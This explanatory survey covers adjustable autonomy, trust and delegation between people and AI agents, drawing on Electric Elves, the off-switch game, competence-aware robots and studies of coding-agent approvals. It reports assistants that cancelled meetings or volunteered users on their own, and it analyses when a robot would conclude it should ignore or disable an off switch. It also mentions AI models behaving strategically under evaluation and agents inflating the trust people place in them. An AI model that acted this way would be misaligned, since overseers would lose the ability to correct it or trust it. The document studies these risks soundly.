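Scerri and colleagues developed these ideas after an earlier method had failed in daily use in Electric Elves, a system of software assistants at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. Each user had an assistant called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user to give a research presentation, order lunch, and track the user's location and post it on a web page. Friday reached its user through a desktop computer, a mobile phone or a Palm VII handheld organiser, which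 could connect to a GPS receiver.

Friday's most frequent and most difficult decision was whether the user would arrive at a meeting on time. The user generally knew best, but constant questions would have annoyed them. While Friday waited for an answer, colleagues could be sitting in the meeting room, not knowing whether to start.

In the first version, Friday learned from its user's past choices by building decision trees, which sort cases with a series of simple tests. It used one tree to choose an action and another to decide whether to ask first. When the second tree told it to ask, Friday waited indefinitely, even if this kept a whole meeting waiting. The developers then added a limit of five minutes, after which Friday acted alone. This improved matters, but when the system began to run round the clock, it made some spectacular mistakes:

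- One Friday cancelled its user's meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its training examples.
- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when its five minutes ran out.
- A third delayed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- A fourth volunteered its user for a presentation that he was unwilling to give.

The waiting rule helps explain why a uniform limit failed. Five minutes was the best limit for A because its own decision was worth only 4 units less than the dispatcher's. If a poor decision by A could wreck the delivery, so that A's decision was worth −20 on average, the difference would be 30 units and the best limit would be 37.5 minutes. Similarly, an assistant needs to wait much longer before it cancels the director's meeting than before it delays a chat between colleagues.

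The 50 delays had a different cause. Friday was following a rule it had learned correctly, but it considered each delay separately and ignored the growing annoyance to everyone else. An agent that plans ahead can work out that one long delay would be better than a series of short ones. In the MDP version, the penalty rose with each delay, and the designers effectively ruled out a fourth.

#### What happened in use

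Ten people in a research group used the system heavily from June to December 2000. Their assistants, called Friday, monitored nearly 700 meetings, from fewer than 20 for some users to more than 250 for others. Most users had about half their meetings delayed, counting regular meetings cancelled when somebody was travelling. Friday usually made at least half of these delays on its own and people made the rest, so users and assistants shared the decisions.

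Scerri and colleagues also used their equations to estimate the value of different strategies. They assumed that users took five minutes on average to reply in the office and an hour when Friday contacted them on a handheld device. The table shows some of the results.

| Meeting and user's location | Act alone | Ask, then take control back | Ask, delay the meeting, then take control back |
|---|---|---|---|
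| Small meeting, user in the office | 14.8 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, user away from the department | 14.8 | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, user in the office | 14.6 | 30.74 | 30.65 |
| Large meeting, user away from the department | 14.6 | 14.6 | 7.7 |

The user was an active participant in the small meetings and a passive one in the large meetings. Asking the user was most valuable when a reply was likely to come quickly, and gained nothing over acting alone when the meeting was large and the user was away. Waiting indefinitely scored −277 in the best of these cases and many trillions below zero in the worst. These scores owe more to the assumption that penalties rise exponentially than to anything about real meetings, but they do explain why people in meeting rooms disliked the first version of Friday so much.

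The MDP's strategies broadly matched these estimates, except that the agent often delayed a meeting before asking, to reduce its uncertainty. This match suggests that the MDP was programmed correctly, but it is weaker evidence that the strategies were right, because the estimates and the MDP shared many assumptions.

Choosing presenters was simpler. The assistants submitted bids that stated whether their users were able and willing to present, and another agent decided when to close the auction, unless the human team leader stepped in first. The agent chose the presenter in five of seven auctions, and the leader chose in the other two, which involved exceptional circumstances such as a first-time visitor. Because the costs and the pattern of bids hardly varied, the researchers found that three lines of code for "ask, then take control back" could replace the MDP. In three past auctions, the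 MDP had closed the bidding with 25, 14 and 29 per cent of the time remaining, and the three lines would have closed it with 26, 20 and 23 per cent remaining.

#### How far to believe it

After the switch to MDPs, the assistants never repeated the four early mistakes. Scerri and colleagues report that the remaining errors were mostly small, such as asking the user a few minutes too soon. Group members sent very few emails about late meetings. They also used Friday to order so many lunches that the owner of a local Subway noticed.

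This is good evidence that the system was usable for months in a real office, which few studies of adjustable autonomy can offer. It is weaker evidence of how much the strategies contributed, because some of the users had built the system, there was no comparison group, and the designers already knew which mistakes the new version had to avoid. The designers also point out that user feedback is too subjective to show whether Friday's choices were optimal.

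Users adapted to the assistants as well. Some began arriving a minute or two early in case Friday marked them as late and delayed the meeting. The group may have become more punctual partly because people were trying to prevent these delays. Users also felt they had less privacy because the system continually posted their whereabouts.

Some users wanted to influence Friday's reasoning, so the researchers let them forbid or require particular states and actions. A user could, for example, stop Friday from moving a meeting to lunchtime, or make it ask before acting when the user was in the office. These rules resemble permissions, but the planner considers them in advance and avoids actions that might later leave it with no permitted choice. Combining ten rules from all the users eliminated 1,180 of the 2,760 states in the meeting model and reduced planning time by 28 per cent.

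The researchers also varied the penalties in the model, and Friday asked most often when the penalty for delaying a meeting was moderate. When the penalty was small, a wrong delay did little harm, so Friday could decide alone. When it was very large, Friday could be confident that it shouldn't delay the meeting. Judging an assistant's caution by how often it asks could therefore mislead people, since fewer questions may mean either that mistakes do little harm or that one option is clearly too harmful.

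### Many agents, few people

Each Friday planned as if its question were the only one. Scerri and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, because handing many decisions to one person makes a prompt reply to any of them less likely. In the delivery service, suppose ten robots ask the dispatcher at once, so that each gets replies at a rate of 0.05 a minute instead of 0.5. The best time limit then falls from five minutes to 30 seconds. If the robots don't know about each other's questions, all ten will wait too long.

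*Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination* (Scerri, Sycara and Tambe, 2004) applies transfer-of-control strategies to large numbers of uncrewed aircraft working with a few people. A small program carries the strategy for a decision around the group, and either gets a human's input or makes the decision itself. The aircraft where the decision arose therefore doesn't have to manage the search for an answer.

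*RIAACT* (Schurr, Marecki and Tambe, 2008), short for "Resolving Inconsistencies in Adjustable Autonomy in Continuous Time", addresses two further difficulties. First, people take an unpredictable amount of time to act, and fixed time steps handle tight deadlines poorly, as the one-minute table showed. Second, people and agents may understand the situation very differently, so that a person's decision looks wrong to the agent that has to carry it out. If the dispatcher sends A down a road that A can see is flooded, A needs time to resolve the disagreement before it either obeys or refuses. Electric Elves did not need to resolve such disagreements because its designers assumed that any reply from a user was correct.

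### Learning when to ask

All these calculations require estimates of how well the agent would do alone. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, developed a method by which a robot learns how much to do alone from the help it receives. They distinguish four levels of autonomy for each action:

- Level 0: a human performs the action.
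- Level 1: the robot asks for approval first.
- Level 2: the robot acts while a human watches and can take over.
- Level 3: the robot acts with no human involved.

At level 1, the human approves or disapproves. At level 2, the human takes over or leaves the robot alone. The robot records these responses and uses them to predict what the human will do in similar situations. It then chooses both an action and a level to reach its goal at the lowest expected cost, which includes the burden on the human.

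Suppose B has to cross a street. Asking for approval takes 2 units of the dispatcher's effort, and the dispatcher always agrees. Watching B cross takes 1 unit, and taking over takes another 6. If the chance of a takeover is q, supervision takes 1 + 6q units on average, which is less effort than asking when q is below 1/6. q is unknown at first, but B learns about it from each supervised crossing.

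A separate record states which levels of autonomy the robot may use for each action in each state, and *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (2020) restates the requirement that the robot's policy never use any other. If a forbidden level seems better, the robot must ask a human for permission to explore it. Basich and colleagues recommend strict initial limits where failure would have serious consequences, as at a busy junction, and looser ones elsewhere.

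The method was tested on a simulated campus delivery robot that had to get through doors and over crosswalks. At first, the robot could use only autonomy levels 0 and 1 at these obstacles. Its model didn't account for poor visibility at some crosswalks, and the meaning of a door's colour varied from building to building. The robot had to learn from human feedback where it could proceed alone.

When it repeated the same delivery, it asked for approval for 45.8 per cent of its actions in the first episode. By episode 25, it performed half its actions under supervision. By episode 150, it had stopped using approval and supervision, performing 87.5 per cent of its actions alone and leaving 12.5 per cent to the human. It had received about 275 responses by the time it was choosing the best level in nearly every situation it could still reach. With a new random delivery in each episode, it needed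 about 375 responses and around 450 episodes to reach a similar standard across the whole campus.

Basich and colleagues stress that the robot needed this help anyway, so learning from the responses created no extra work, which is an advantage over training sessions in which somebody has to label examples. But they also point out that the middle levels disappeared because of the costs in this simulation, and a different task could make supervision worth keeping permanently.

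They also prove that the robot will eventually settle on the least costly level for every action if it keeps encountering every relevant situation, the human's responses are consistent and eventually stable, and the human is willing to permit each step on the way to that level. Because of the last condition, a dispatcher who never agrees to supervise B at a crossing may prevent it from reaching level 3, even if the dispatcher would have been happy with the result.

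In this work, "competence" means the most cost-effective level of autonomy given how the human actually responds, so it describes the robot and the human together. A nervous dispatcher who keeps taking over makes B less competent, even if B drives perfectly. A dispatcher who approves every request without reading it is more dangerous, because B will learn to expect approval and may then ask for permission to stop seeking it.

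The robot may also be unable to identify the reason for a human's response. Basich and colleagues give the example of a robot that can push doors open but can't pull them. A careful human approves only the doors that open with a push. If the robot can't tell the two kinds apart, these sensible answers will seem random. It will still settle on a level of autonomy, but probably a low one, and will keep asking about doors it could open.

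Another problem with Level 3 is that it produces no feedback. If B's brakes wear out after it has learned to cross alone, its record of the dispatcher's past responses will be out of date, and its new mistakes won't correct it. B would need occasional supervision or some way to monitor its own brakes.

### The value of letting someone stop you

So far we have assumed that the human's decision is worth more than the robot's. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a paper on the safety of advanced AI, explains where this extra value can come from and when it disappears. In its model, a robot aims to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human either allow it or switch the robot off.

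Let U be the action's value to the human, with 0 for switching off. If the robot acts immediately, its expected value is E[U], the average of U over everything the robot considers possible. If it switches itself off, it gets 0. If it defers to a human who knows U and chooses rationally, the action goes ahead only when U is positive, so the result is whichever of U and 0 is larger. Whatever U turns out to be, that result is at least as good as both alternatives, and averaging preserves this:

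E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Deferring is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, even if it has little doubt about which. Suppose A believes there is an 80 per cent chance that the short road is dry, in which case taking it is worth 10, and a 20 per cent chance that it is flooded, in which case taking it is worth −20. Cancelling the trip is worth 0. Acting immediately is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the dispatcher knows whether the road is flooded and can stop A, deferring is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, because A takes the road only when it is dry.

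The inequality depends on the human choosing well. Suppose the dispatcher gives the right answer with probability q, whether the road is dry or flooded. Deferring is then worth:

0.8 × 10 × q − 0.2 × 20 × (1 − q) = 12q − 4

This exceeds 4 only if q is above two-thirds. If the dispatcher is right 60 per cent of the time, deferring is worth 3.2, and A would do better to ignore the dispatcher and drive. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Giving the toddler a large red off switch would be irresponsible, because the car can usually choose the right action and the toddler can't.

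They also analyse a human whose mistakes are more common when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring is:

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π′ measures how sharply the human's chance of allowing the action rises with its value, and Pr(C) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is larger when the robot is uncertain about the action's value and the human responds to that value. The second is the loss the robot would expect if the human overruled it at random. When the second term is larger, the robot should follow its own guess.

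*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) argues that the original paper's assumptions of bell-shaped beliefs and a particular pattern of human errors are usually unrealistic. It extends the result to any pattern of beliefs and errors, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. This makes the argument easier to apply, but a robot would still need reliable estimates of those statistics, including how often the human is wrong. An overconfident robot could underestimate the human and conclude, without any error in its arithmetic, that it should ignore the off switch.

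Designers can't solve this just by making the robot doubt everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants is more willing to defer but produces less value, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They also assume that the human's choice is the robot's only source of information about U. If A could learn about the flood another way, it might have an incentive to disable the switch, investigate, and decide for itself.

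The game has no penalty for waiting, but one is easy to add. If the dispatcher is always right, deferring gives A an advantage of 4 units, and a delay with a penalty of more than 4 units outweighs it. If the dispatcher is right 90 per cent of the time, the advantage shrinks to 2.8 units, so a shorter delay is enough to outweigh it. An agent can therefore have good reason to act without an answer, even when it would have accepted one.

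The advantage of 4 units equals the difference in quality in the earlier waiting example, so with the same reply rate and penalty for waiting, A should again wait five minutes for a reliable dispatcher. If no reply comes, A should take the short road, because acting alone is still worth more than cancelling. If the chance of a flood rises to 40 per cent, taking the road without an answer is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, which is less than the 0 for cancelling. A correct answer would be worth 6 on average, which justifies a wait of seven and a half minutes. If the dispatcher still hasn't replied by then, A should cancel by staying where it is and telling B to stop waiting at the gate.

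## Trust as a reason to grant autonomy

Any rule for handing over a decision needs an estimate of how well the other party would decide. If that estimate makes the dispatcher willing to rely on robot B for a task, the dispatcher trusts B with that task. Trust is a reason to let B decide more for itself, but the dispatcher can have good reasons to keep a decision even when it trusts B, and it can hand over a decision without trusting B much.

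### Trust, trustworthiness, reliance and control

*Trust should correspond to Trustworthiness* (Centeio Jorge, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes an agent's trustworthiness, which is a fact about that agent, from trust, which is another agent's belief about that fact. If B's brakes have worn out since the dispatcher last checked them, B has become less trustworthy, but the dispatcher's trust in B has stayed the same.

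Reliance is the decision to send B, and it depends on more than trust. The dispatcher may trust B completely and still send A because A is nearer, or may have serious doubts about B and send it because A has broken down. Control is the dispatcher's means of noticing or correcting what B does once it is sent, such as a camera feed or a stop button.

People often have to judge trustworthiness from outward signs. *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept* (Marsh, 1994) gives the example of a driver whose car has broken down on a motorway. If a stranger in garage overalls arrives in a pick-up truck and offers to help, the driver will probably accept, but if the stranger came in jeans and an old Volkswagen Beetle, the driver would ask a lot of questions first. The overalls are useful evidence, although an untrustworthy person could also wear them.

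### Marsh's formula

Marsh wanted a description of trust that a programmer could build into an artificial agent, and said that he would "prefer to be obviously wrong rather than imprecise". He starts from general trust, which is how far one agent trusts another overall, and adjusts it to the situation:

situational trust = utility × importance × general trust

Utility is what the first agent expects to gain from the situation, and importance is how much the situation matters to it. Negative trust values represent distrust. Trust can approach 1 but not reach it, because Marsh treats 1 as blind trust.

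The first agent then compares its situational trust with a cooperation threshold:

threshold = perceived risk ÷ (perceived competence + general trust) × importance

An agent relies on another agent if its situational trust in that agent is above a threshold. Suppose a dispatcher's general trust in agent B is 0.7, and B's perceived competence at carrying vaccines to the clinic is 0.8. The delivery has a utility of 0.8 and an importance of 0.9. The dispatcher considers the delivery once on a dry morning and once during a flood warning, and only the perceived risk differs between the two cases.

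| Conditions | Perceived risk | Situational trust | Threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry morning | 0.3 | 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.50 | 0.3 ÷ 1.5 × 0.9 = 0.18 | Send B |
| Flood warning | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.9 ÷ 1.5 × 0.9 = 0.54 | Don't send B |

The dispatcher trusts B equally in both cases but delegates in only one. The model's most useful feature is that it separates the dispatcher's opinion of B from the decision to rely on B.

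The formulas also have some odd consequences. Importance appears on both sides of the comparison, so it cancels out, and the dispatcher should send B whenever:

utility × general trust × (competence + general trust) > risk

Here the left side is 0.84 regardless of importance. A dispatcher who thinks the delivery is vital will therefore make the same decision as one who barely cares about it, unless importance also changes how they perceive the risk. Marsh's thesis discusses problems with importance, and this is a serious one, since many people would want to be more careful with a vital delivery.

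Multiplication also causes trouble with negative numbers. If the dispatcher distrusts B at −0.5 and expects harm from an errand with a utility of −0.5, the product is positive, so the formula gives the dispatcher some trust in B for that errand. A programmer would have to exclude such cases separately.

General trust also changes over time, so an agent needs a way to choose one value from its memory. In Marsh's account, an optimist uses the highest value and a pessimist the lowest. If the dispatcher's trust in B has varied between 0.4 and 0.9, a pessimistic dispatcher will send B only when the risk is below 0.38, while an optimistic one with the same memory will send it even in the flood.

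Marsh ran simple trusting agents in a simulated testbed and showed that a program can use these formulas to make decisions. It is less clear what a trust value of 0.7 means, or why it should be added to a competence value. Marsh's view of the formalism as a tool for discussing trust clearly, rather than a final statement of what trust is, seems about right.

### The beliefs behind the number

Castelfranchi and Falcone object to treating trust as a single number. In their theory, the dispatcher's trust in B is based on several beliefs. The dispatcher believes that B is competent and willing to do the task, that the circumstances will allow it, and that the dispatcher needs B or would at least do better by relying on B. For a robot, willingness may mean only that its program gives the task enough priority for the robot to finish it.

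Suppose the dispatcher estimates that B has a 60 per cent chance of getting a parcel to the pharmacy. If the estimate is low because B has a poor camera, the dispatcher can repair it or send A in front. If B tends to abandon long trips to recharge, the dispatcher can change B's priorities. If the reason is that the bridge might be closed, nothing is wrong with B. Marsh's threshold includes competence, but the dispatcher couldn't tell from a low value for general trust which of these problems to fix.

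The reason for the low estimate also affects how much autonomy B should have. A poor camera is a reason to let B decide less. But if the problem is the bridge, and B will see it before the dispatcher does, the low estimate can be a reason to give B more autonomy, because letting B choose another route can improve the chance of success.

The beliefs also matter after a failure. If B arrives late because the police closed the bridge, the dispatcher learns very little about B from the delay. Lowering B's score after every late delivery would penalize B for the closure, and might lead the dispatcher to take away the freedom B needed to avoid it.

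### Integrity and compliance

Research on human organisations offers another list of reasons to trust: ability, benevolence and integrity, which Mayer, Davis and Schoorman proposed in 1995. Centeio Jorge and colleagues apply these factors to teams of people and artificial agents. Ability is having the skills needed in a particular domain. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the truster for reasons other than profit. Integrity is keeping to principles that the truster finds acceptable.

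Bradshaw and colleagues, whose work on KAoS dealt with enforceable limits on software agents, also name competence and benevolence. Their other factor is whether someone can make the agent comply with the rules if it doesn't do so by itself.

Integrity and compliance can support the same decision for different reasons. If B has integrity, it will stay out of the market square even when nobody is watching. If B can be made to comply, it may try to enter the square, but the dispatcher or a separate program can stop it. Integrity is more useful when the radio fails, while compliance is more useful when B's principles turn out to have a gap, or when the dispatcher has only just met B and can't tell what its principles are.

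Compliance fits badly into Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust, which is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". On that definition, a stop button is a reason to rely on B without trusting it. Bradshaw and colleagues' list makes better sense as an account of what people need before they will accept an agent. It would be strange to leave compliance out of such an account when the agent is a machine that somebody can stop or reprogram.

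Both lists can mislead if read as descriptions of the agent alone, so Centeio Jorge and colleagues define trustworthiness relative to the truster. B may drive equally well whoever employs it, but its benevolence is towards somebody, and the dispatcher may accept its principles while a shopkeeper whose doorway it blocks does not. The definitions they quote also depend partly on perception, since benevolence is the extent to which the other party "is believed" to want to do good. An objective measure of trustworthiness would need to assess how far that party actually wants to do good.

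### Trust and control

Monitoring can make it reasonable to rely on an agent that the dispatcher doesn't trust very much. Suppose a successful vaccine delivery is worth 10 units, a spoiled box costs 30, and the dispatcher gives B a 70 per cent chance of success. Sending B unmonitored is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2. A temperature alarm and regular reports would take 2 units of the dispatcher's attention and catch 80 per cent of failures in time to save the vaccines. Sending B is then worth:

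0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.2 × 30 − 2 = 3.2

The dispatcher can now send B, though its trust in B is no higher than before. In general, if p is the chance of success, d the share of failures that monitoring catches, L the loss from a failure and m the cost of monitoring, monitoring is worthwhile when:

(1 − p) × d × L > m

With these figures, monitoring is worthwhile only while p is below about 0.92. If the dispatcher comes to believe that B succeeds 95 per cent of the time, sending B is worth 8 without monitoring and 7.2 with it. The dispatcher should then stop monitoring, which gives B more autonomy.

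Castelfranchi and Falcone distinguish strict trust (in the other agent) from broad trust (in the whole arrangement, including the checks). Control substitutes for strict trust and adds to broad trust. The dispatcher in the example has little strict trust in B but reasonable broad trust that the vaccines will arrive cold or come back in time.

Monitoring can also damage trust. If the dispatcher requires a human courier to photograph every door, the courier may take this as a sign of distrust and stop doing anything beyond the instructions. Centeio Jorge and colleagues regard an agent's trust in the person who relies on it as a sign of its benevolence towards that person, which suggests a mechanism for this. If the photographs make the courier trust the dispatcher less, the courier may also become less benevolent towards the dispatcher, and so less trustworthy. A robot that has no model of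 the dispatcher's attitude wouldn't react this way.

Constant monitoring can also damage the dispatcher's trust in B. A dispatcher who watches B's camera all day will see the robot stop for pigeons and hesitate at puddles, and may lose confidence in it even though it delivers every parcel on time. If B does well under constant monitoring, the dispatcher still has little evidence of what B would do without it.

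Clear instructions make it easier to decide what to monitor. *Trust and Delegation* (Miller, 2014) compares delegation to a contract in which the subordinate may act freely within certain limits without being blamed. The supervisor can judge performance against those limits. After a failure, the supervisor can ask whether the subordinate heard the instruction, understood its terms in the same way, and was able to carry it out. Miller cites research on anaesthetists who supervise several subordinates. These supervisors want to review the plans at the start and hear periodic updates, and they accept interruptions when something departs significantly from the plan.

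No instruction can cover everything, however. The dispatcher who tells B to hurry is trusting it to know that it shouldn't cut through a playground. Similarly, a football captain doesn't have to tell the team not to shoot the opposing players, because everyone already shares the rules of the game and of society. Miller calls these unspoken assumptions a "backplane" and thinks it is hard to give machines a full and consistent set. An agent that has some of them can at least question an order that conflicts with one. For instance, an uncrewed aircraft could warn its supervisor that a plan would leave it too little fuel to return.

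Miller also argued in 2014 that delegating to machines avoids one source of mistrust between people, because machines had never intentionally misled a supervisor about whether they were following instructions. It is no longer safe to rely on this, given the experiments Tomašev and colleagues cite in which AI models behaved strategically during training or evaluation.

### When trust matches trustworthiness

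Centeio Jorge and colleagues call trust appropriate when it corresponds to the other agent's actual trustworthiness. Too much trust leads to misuse, such as letting somebody drive who can't. Too little leads to disuse, such as walking when a perfectly good driver has offered a lift. In their formal account, with Bel for belief and W for trustworthiness, agent x's trust in agent y is:

T(x, y) = Bel_x(W_y(x))

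This is x's belief about how trustworthy y is towards x. Trust is appropriate when the belief is correct:

Bel_x(W_y(x)) = W_y(x)

Trust in a team runs in both directions, so an artificial agent also has to judge people. Centeio Jorge and colleagues imagine a car that a human normally drives by following the agent's instructions, with the agent taking over when it recognises danger. The agent has to predict whether the human will follow an instruction. This depends partly on whether the human trusts the agent, so the agent needs a belief about the human's belief about the agent's own trustworthiness:

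Bel_agent(Bel_human(W_agent(human)))

The agent must compare the human's trust with an estimate of its own trustworthiness, much like the museum robot's self-trust, to recognise when the human trusts it too much or too little. Suppose the dispatcher is deciding whether A should drive alone after dark, and all four quantities range from 0 to 1.

| Dispatcher's trust in A | A's actual trustworthiness | A's estimate of its own trustworthiness | A's estimate of the dispatcher's trust | What A should conclude from its estimates |
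|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | It should warn the dispatcher about its camera |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | It should show the dispatcher its record of night deliveries |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Nothing is wrong |

In the last row, A and the dispatcher agree but are both wrong. Mutual trust therefore isn't enough for safety. Comparing beliefs can't reveal an error that both sides share, so somebody has to test the camera.

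An agent that can model how much people trust it could also use that model to gain trust it doesn't deserve. Centeio Jorge and colleagues say that an agent might change its trustworthiness or "simply how it lets the human perceive it", for example by starting to justify its instructions. Justifications help if they are true and relevant. If A merely sounds more confident, the dispatcher's trust will rise but A's driving won't improve. The requirement that trust match trustworthiness rules this out as a goal, but designers would have to build that requirement into the agent.

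Centeio Jorge and colleagues combine ability, benevolence and integrity in a weighted sum. This is simple, but it lets one quality make up for the absence of another. If ability has a weight of 0.5 and the other two have weights of 0.25, a robot with perfect benevolence and integrity but no ability still scores 0.5. A designer could avoid this by multiplying the three or by setting a minimum for each. They propose which beliefs an agent needs, but acknowledge that an appropriate level of belief is difficult to formalise and measure.

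### Trust along a chain of delegations

Estimating trust becomes harder when the delegatee passes work on to another agent. Suppose A carries half of its parcels itself and gives the rest to B without telling the dispatcher. A delivers 90 per cent of its own parcels on time, and B delivers 50 per cent. The dispatcher sees that 70 per cent of the parcels given to A arrive on time and concludes that A is a mediocre driver. It may then restrict A's choice of routes, even though the actual problem is that A gives parcels to an unreliable partner.

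Trusting A to drive and trusting A to choose another driver are separate judgements, because A may be excellent at one and poor at the other. The dispatcher could reasonably let A pick any street but require approval before it hands a parcel to another driver.

Researchers often treat the choice of a delegatee as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs and must balance trying new ones against using the best one found so far. *Revisiting MAB based approaches to recursive delegation* (2023) considers open systems, where the agents belong to different organisations and nobody can inspect their goals or mental states. It reports that modified versions of the standard bandit algorithms can perform better when delegatees may delegate in turn.

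*Transparent Task Delegation in Multi-Agent Systems Using the QuAD-V Framework* (Baqueta, Morveli-Espinoza and Tacla, 2025) describes how a delegator can rate possible partners. Each partner first makes an offer that estimates its own performance, for instance on time and cost. After the task, the delegator compares the offer with the result. If a partner offered to finish in 20 minutes and took 25, its score for time is 20 ÷ 25 = 0.8. If it took 20 minutes or less, its score is 1.

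The delegator can combine such scores into a social image, based on its own past dealings with the partner, or a reputation, based on the ratings of many delegators. It can also use the partner's know-how, which consists of ratings that the partner has collected from earlier clients and can show to new ones. Each of these measures applies to a particular task. In one of Baqueta and colleagues' examples, a buyer regards the same seller as good for books and poor for magazines.

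The model also counts how often a partner refuses work and how often it succeeds. Delegators use these measures to vote on arguments for and against the partner, such as that it is usually available. The votes and arguments produce an acceptance score from 0 to 1, and a delegator may choose the partner if the score is at least 0.5. The process also gives the delegator an explanation for its choice, so the dispatcher could learn that A rejected B because B was busy too often, not because it was slow.

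Baqueta and colleagues tested the model on a simulated network of petroleum pipelines, in which each agent is a base that can store the product temporarily and pass it to another. They report that the model helped delegators find partners with high success rates, low rejection rates and accurate estimates. A weakness in the scoring is that a partner can protect its score by promising little. If B always says 40 minutes and takes 25, it gets full marks for time. The delegator therefore has to consider how good the offer is as well as how accurate it turned out to be.

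In 2026, Baqueta and others presented a further model that deals directly with chains of delegation, in which agents can break a task into parts and delegate them, and the recipients can do the same. Agents choose partners by combining records of past performance with social image, reputation and references. The researchers compared the model with methods that treat each delegation as a single episode and ignore what the delegatee passes on. The model had a particular advantage when agents' behaviour could change over time.

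That result makes sense in the delivery service. If A replaces B with a third robot that delivers 95 per cent of its parcels on time, A's overall rate rises from 70 to about 93 per cent, but its historical average will reflect B's performance for months. A dispatcher who knows about the change can update the estimate at once. Outside a simulation, how well any such model works depends on whether agents honestly report which partners they used.

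A long chain also requires more trust in each member than a short one does. If five carriers each succeed 95 per cent of the time and their failures are independent, a parcel passed through all five arrives only about 77 per cent of the time. The dispatcher may therefore trust each carrier enough to use it alone but still have good reason not to let them form a chain.

### Does more trust justify more autonomy?

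Suppose B has done well for a month, and the dispatcher now trusts it more and concludes that it should have more autonomy. The conclusion may be right, but it depends on several assumptions.

First, the increase in trust must be justified. A month without complaints is good evidence if the dispatcher would have heard about any problems, but much weaker evidence if B had several near misses with pedestrians that nobody reported.

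The trust must also apply to the decisions that B would gain. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) points out that people usually trust others with categories of tasks, so good Python code on one project suggests an ability to write good Python code on another. Delegators who insisted on evidence about every specific task would rarely have enough to delegate anything, but they would get poor results if they transferred trust too freely. The paper leaves open how to balance these risks and how to handle a new agent or task with no record.

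For B, it helps to ask which abilities the old and new tasks share. A month of carrying leaflets by day is good evidence that B can find its way to the clinic, but little evidence that it can drive there at night and none that it can keep the vaccines cold.

Even well-founded trust may not rise far enough to change the decision. In the example of Marsh's formula, raising the dispatcher's general trust from 0.6 to 0.7 raises the highest acceptable risk from 0.67 to 0.84. The flood's risk of 0.9 is still too high. The increase changes what B may do only when the risk is between 0.67 and 0.84.

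B must also be the right one to decide. If only the dispatcher can see the tide gauge, it should keep the choice of road during a flood, however much it trusts B's driving. A dispatcher might also keep some decisions to stay in practice, since Mateescu warns that delegation can erode human judgement.

The most easily missed assumption is that B will behave as well with more autonomy as it did with less. If the dispatcher had to approve each of B's crossings, B's good record depended partly on the dispatcher. B may have proposed a dangerous crossing once a week, which the dispatcher refused. The number of refusals is therefore better evidence of how B would behave alone than the number of accidents. A cautious dispatcher could stop requiring approval on one quiet street and monitor B there for a while.

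If all these assumptions hold, there is a good case for letting B decide. But trust isn't the only reason to do so. A dispatcher who can't see the bridge may have to leave the choice of route to a robot they barely trust. B's autonomy therefore doesn't imply that anyone judged it reliable.

### What people do as they gain experience

Measurements of AI coding agents, which write and change programs, show how the autonomy that people grant changes in practice. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* analysed millions of interactions with the company's models through its public programming interface and in Claude Code, its coding agent. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn on automatic approval.

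According to jc-aiwiki's summary of the study, users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20 per cent of the time, compared with over 40 per cent for users with 750 sessions or more. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, about 9 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for people who had used it around ten times.

People who trust an agent more may also interrupt it more, because once they have turned approvals off, they can stop a bad action only by interrupting. A user who approves each action can simply refuse a bad one. In the scheme of Basich and colleagues, users who turn approvals off have moved from the level where the robot asks first to the level where it acts under supervision, which gives the agent more autonomy but leaves them some control.

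The figures are weaker evidence that users' trust has grown. The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces text from the study, says the automatic approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025. It describes the gradual shift as suggesting "a steady accumulation of trust", but cautions that some users may just have been changing the default settings to suit preferences they already had. People who disliked the agent may also have stopped using it before they reached 750 sessions, leaving a group that had trusted it more from the start.

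The longest periods of independent work also grew. jc-aiwiki reports that the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, while the median stayed at about 45 seconds. Because the rise was smooth and didn't jump when new models came out, Anthropic inferred that existing models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. The pattern suggests that something besides the release of better models was involved. But turn length measures how long users let the agent work, and we can't tell whether they should have let it work longer without knowing how good the work was.

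Approvals may also rise because people stop looking carefully. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examined people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents. Across ten groups of reviews ordered by experience, approvals generally rose and requests for changes generally fell. The median review took 3.9 hours in the early period and 13.5 hours in the late one, but the increase may reflect longer waits in a queue rather than longer reading.

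To check whether the agents had simply improved, the study also looked at 108 reviewers who had reviewed code from at least two agents. If one agent's code had improved, approvals should have risen mainly for that agent, whereas habituation should raise them for every agent. This comparison can't rule out that several agents improved during the same period. A better test would give reviewers code with known faults and measure how many they caught as they gained experience.

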